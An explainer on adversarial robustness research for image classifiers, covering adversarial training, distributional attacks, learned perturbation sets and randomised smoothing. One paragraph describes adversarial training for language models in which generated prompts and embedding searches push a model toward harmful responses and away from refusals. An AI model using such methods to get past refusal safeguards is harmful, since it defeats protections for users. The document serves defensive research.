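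Searches can also miss weaknesses in practice. The EEG bandit, for example, missed some in the support vector machine that both generators found. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. If a search fools a classifier on 90 of 100 images and a generator fools it on two of the remaining ten, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 8%, even if its accuracy against the generator alone is 20%.

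## Training classifiers on generated examples

A developer who uses a generator to find a classifier's errors can also train the classifier on those errors. Adversarial training does this at every step of training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack on each image, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on the results. In practice, the trainer finds a δ for each image in a batch, treats it as fixed and takes one gradient step on θ.

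Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. With seven steps of PGD, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes through the classifier instead of one. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 76 epochs requires 3.8 million adversarial examples, so a generator can save more computation than its own training takes. It can also produce different adversarial examples from the same image by varying its random code.

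### When the classifier learns the attack

The classifier may learn to resist only the attack it trains against. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack, was 79.9% against FGSM and 0.04% against 100 steps of PGD. With another defence, feature scattering, robust accuracy was 68.8% against the same PGD attack but 37.5% against an attack that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of an image from another class.

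Training on a generator's examples carries the same risk, because the classifier has to resist only the perturbations that the generator can produce. Updating the generator alongside the classifier lets the generator exploit new weaknesses, but still only with perturbations it can produce.

### A distribution of attacks for each image

Dong and colleagues replace the single worst perturbation with a distribution p(δ) for each image, and the inner problem becomes

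max over p of E_p[ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Choosing a distribution of perturbations to maximize the average loss is, on its own, equivalent to ordinary adversarial training. An average can never exceed the largest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. For example, if two perturbations have losses of 2.0 and 1.8, any mixture of them has an average loss below 2.0.

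Dong and colleagues therefore add λ·H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution p. The best distribution then has a density proportional to exp(L/λ) within the budget, much like the reweighted prior of GAALV's ideal encoder. In the example with two perturbations, the one with the higher loss gets 88% of the probability at λ = 0.1 and 55% at λ = 1.

They approximate this distribution in three ways:

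- **A search for each image.** Each colour value changes by ε·tanh(μ + σ·r), where r is standard Gaussian noise. Seven gradient steps, with five random draws in each, fit a μ and σ to every value.
- **A generator for μ and σ.** One network outputs both numbers for every colour value.
- **An implicit generator.** A network g turns the image and a code z of 64 random numbers into a perturbation, δ = g(z; x).

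Training with the generators is nearly twice as fast as PGD training, while training with the search is nearly five times slower. Besides the clean image, both generators receive the gradient of the loss at that image and at its FGSM example, because earlier work had found that the image alone gave poor results. They therefore still need two backward passes through the classifier to generate an adversarial example.

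Anyone repeating the experiment should check the scale of the entropy term, because the printed formula sums the entropy over all 3,072 colour values, while the experiments probably averaged it. With the sum, halving the spread of every value would lower the weighted entropy term by about 21 at the paper's λ of 0.01, usually far more than the attack could gain by raising the classifier's loss. The best distribution would then be close to uniform noise, yet the learned distributions fool a PGD-trained classifier about as often as PGD does.

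### Entropy without a density

The implicit generator has no formula for p(δ), so nobody can compute its entropy directly. For a given image, however,

H(δ) = H(z) − H(z|δ) + H(δ|z).

H(z) is constant because the distribution of codes never changes. If the output has a tiny, fixed amount of noise, H(δ|z) is constant too. Only H(z|δ) depends on the generator, and it is low when the code can be inferred from the perturbation.

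Computing H(z|δ) requires the true distribution of codes given a perturbation, which is also unknown. Dong and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, q, which comes from their second network, the one that predicts z from the perturbation. Since a KL divergence is never negative, any q gives a lower bound:

H(δ) ≥ E[ log q(z | g(z; x)) ] + constant.

If the perturbation contains no information about one of the code's numbers, which is uniform between −1 and 1, the best q has a standard deviation of 0.58 and the average log-density is −0.87. If q predicts the number to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the average rises to 0.88. Over all 64 numbers, the gain is about 112, which adds 1.1 to the objective at λ = 0.01.

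The bound rewards a generator for making the code z recoverable from its perturbations, even if the perturbations barely differ. A generator could encode z in a faint pattern in one corner and keep the rest of the perturbation the same. NAG's diversity term would give little reward for this because it compares the classifier's outputs.

### What the distribution adds

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all six attacks.

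| Training examples | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 94.8% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 86.9% | 58.3% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Generator, one δ per image | 88.2% | 65.5% | 47.1% | not reported |
| Distribution, search for each image | 86.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| Distribution, generator for μ and σ | 87.8% | 62.4% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
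| Distribution, implicit generator | 88.0% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 49.8% |

The third row is the best control for the generator's randomness, since it uses the same classifier and generator architecture without a distribution. Training with that generator produced a slightly less robust classifier than training with PGD, while the two generators with distributions produced more robust classifiers than PGD did. The control may be weak, though, because it is Dong and colleagues' own version of an earlier method whose published results they could not reproduce.

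Classifiers trained with generators also lose more accuracy when the attack changes from FGSM to PGD. The drop is 18 points for the deterministic generator and 11 to 14 for the other two, compared with 9 for PGD training. The generator-trained classifiers may have specialised partly in resisting weak attacks.

The advantage over PGD training shrinks when PGD training is done well. With a larger network, early stopping and a better weight decay, PGD training reached 54.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD, and the three distributional versions reached 54.4% to 55.0%. The version with the implicit generator classified 23 more images correctly than PGD training did, out of 10,000.

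### Robust accuracy since 2020

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lists 98 models from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy is 53.4%, and the most robust model has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues' 50% is a little below that average, and AutoAttack might lower it further. Even the most robust model is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one.

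Generative models now also supply extra training images for the attacker to perturb. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10. It also uses a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal, and reports improvements in clean and robust accuracy. But more data may not raise robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the adversarial images also fooled people.

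### Later methods that train on distributions

Jagatap and colleagues developed a similar idea to Dong and colleagues' in the same year. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, train on samples from a distribution that favours points with high loss close to the training data. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) samples from a density proportional to

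exp( c₂ · L(x', y) − c₁ · ‖x' − x‖₂² ).

With c₂ = 1/λ, the first part matches Dong and colleagues' best distribution, and a gradual distance penalty replaces the hard budget. The sampler is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small gradient step and adds noise. It needs no generator but must be rerun for every image.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) models clean images, adversarial examples and labels together. Adversarial examples tend to lie where clean data are rare, and the training is meant to move them back to denser regions.

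For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) combines a generator with a search. A diffusion model produces varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful response. A search then perturbs each prompt's embeddings to make that response more likely and a refusal less likely, and training adjusts the language model to reverse both effects. The search can find weaknesses near each prompt that the generator would miss.

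The term "distributional" sometimes has another meaning. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) studies networks that trade to offset financial risk. The attacker changes the distribution of the entire dataset, with one overall limit on the change, whereas Dong and colleagues set a separate limit for each image.

### Learning the allowed changes from pairs

All the image defences above that set a limit use a norm, which excludes harmless changes such as fog or a different light. Wong and Kolter instead learn the limit from data. Using their conditional VAE, trained on pairs of clean and altered images, they define the allowed changes as

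S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

Here g is the decoder, and the code z is measured in standard deviations from the centre of the prior for x. An attacker can run PGD on z, and a trainer can use the resulting images for adversarial training. Only the collected pairs indicate which changes preserve the true label, because the learned set has no separate check on it.

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode altered images from a validation set and take the largest distance from the centre. They prefer a perturbation set that is too large to one that is too small, which would leave out real changes.

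#### Two criteria for a good set

The first criterion, the necessary subset property, matters for worst-case attacks and requires the set to contain a close approximation of each real altered image. The second, sufficient likelihood, matters for random training samples and requires real altered images to be probable under random draws of codes from the ball. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE meets both criteria, with errors that depend on how well training has minimised its reconstruction and KL terms.

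Neither criterion excludes bad images from the set. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero almost everywhere but has a narrow spike. If the spike is narrow enough, the error can reach 100 and still average less than 0.01. Random sampling would almost never find the spike, but an attacker's search might.

The approximations are also imperfect, with a mean squared error of 0.005 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. That is a typical error of about 18 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 5 if Wong and Kolter standardised them. Perturbations of up to 8 levels are enough to fool an undefended classifier, so a classifier could be right on every image in the set and still be wrong on the real corrupted image that one of them approximates. Wong and Kolter state that the worst loss over the set is an upper bound on the loss for real altered images, but this is strictly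 true only if the approximation error is zero.

### Results on corruptions and lighting

The CIFAR-10 experiment used twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity. The full radius was 28, and half of the corrupted images had codes within a radius of 3.9. In the table, "new corruptions" are three kinds absent from every classifier's training data. The last two columns give accuracy when PGD searches the codes within each radius.

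| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the decoder | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial samples from the decoder | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| PGD-type training on pixels, L∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

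The attack columns favour the classifiers trained with the decoder, because the attacker uses the same decoder. The columns for ordinary and new corruptions are more independent, and there too both classifiers did better than the one trained on real corrupted images. Random samples gave nearly all of this benefit. The adversarial search helped mainly against attacks with a large radius, adding 12 points at 10.2. (Wong and Kolter compare 66% with 17.8% at radius 3.9 in their text, but the second figure should be 37.2%.)

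The lighting experiment used 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as wood or fabric. Training on the real photographs gave the best accuracy under ordinary lighting changes, 45.2% compared with 41.7% for adversarial training. Under attack at the full radius of 17, adversarial training reached 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. Some of the attacks at that radius cast dark shadows over objects, so the learned set included changes that hide what the classifier is supposed to recognise.

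### Certificates over codes

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger search would fail. Randomised smoothing can give one that holds with high probability. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within a radius of

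r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. With σ = 1.22 and p = 0.9, the radius is 1.56.

Wong and Kolter add the noise to the latent code instead of the pixels, so the radius measures changes such as blur or fog. They use 10,000 noise samples per image and accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The certified columns show the share of CIFAR-10 test images for which the vote is correct and provably stays the same within that radius.

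| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The second 86.7% may be a copying error, since it would mean every correctly classified image was also certified at radius 2.7. For lighting, the method certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half the lighting changes.

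At σ = 3.19, a certificate for radius 10.2 requires all 10,000 draws to agree, and they never did. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noisy codes are too far from the centre, at a typical distance of about 23, but the distance is probably much larger. Their decoder takes 500 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of about 22 at σ = 1 and about 71 at σ = 3.19. The latter is far beyond the full radius of 28, and at that distance the decoder's output may no longer resemble any real corruption.

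#### What a certificate covers

A certificate over the learned set covers only changes that the decoder can produce from codes within the certified radius. Wong and Kolter left noise corruptions out of the training pairs, so a certificate against blur and fog does not guarantee robustness to a PGD attack on the pixels. It also does not cover types of weather missing from the data.

Even for changes inside the set, a defender who receives only the altered image g(u, x) cannot compute the certified vote. That vote uses the decoder's images g(u + noise, x), where u is the attacker's code, and the defender knows neither u nor x. Using the altered image as the decoder's context gives a different vote, which the certificate does not cover. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because the defender can add noise directly to an altered image x + δ, and (x + δ) + noise equals x + (δ + noise). *Position*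 (2025) likewise describes the guarantees of randomised smoothing as guarantees against additive perturbations.

The problem does not arise for images generated from known codes. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies latent smoothing to such images to compare an ordinary bird classifier with a concept bottleneck, which predicts named features and then uses them to choose the species. The ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy under smoothing and larger certified radii, especially with more noise.
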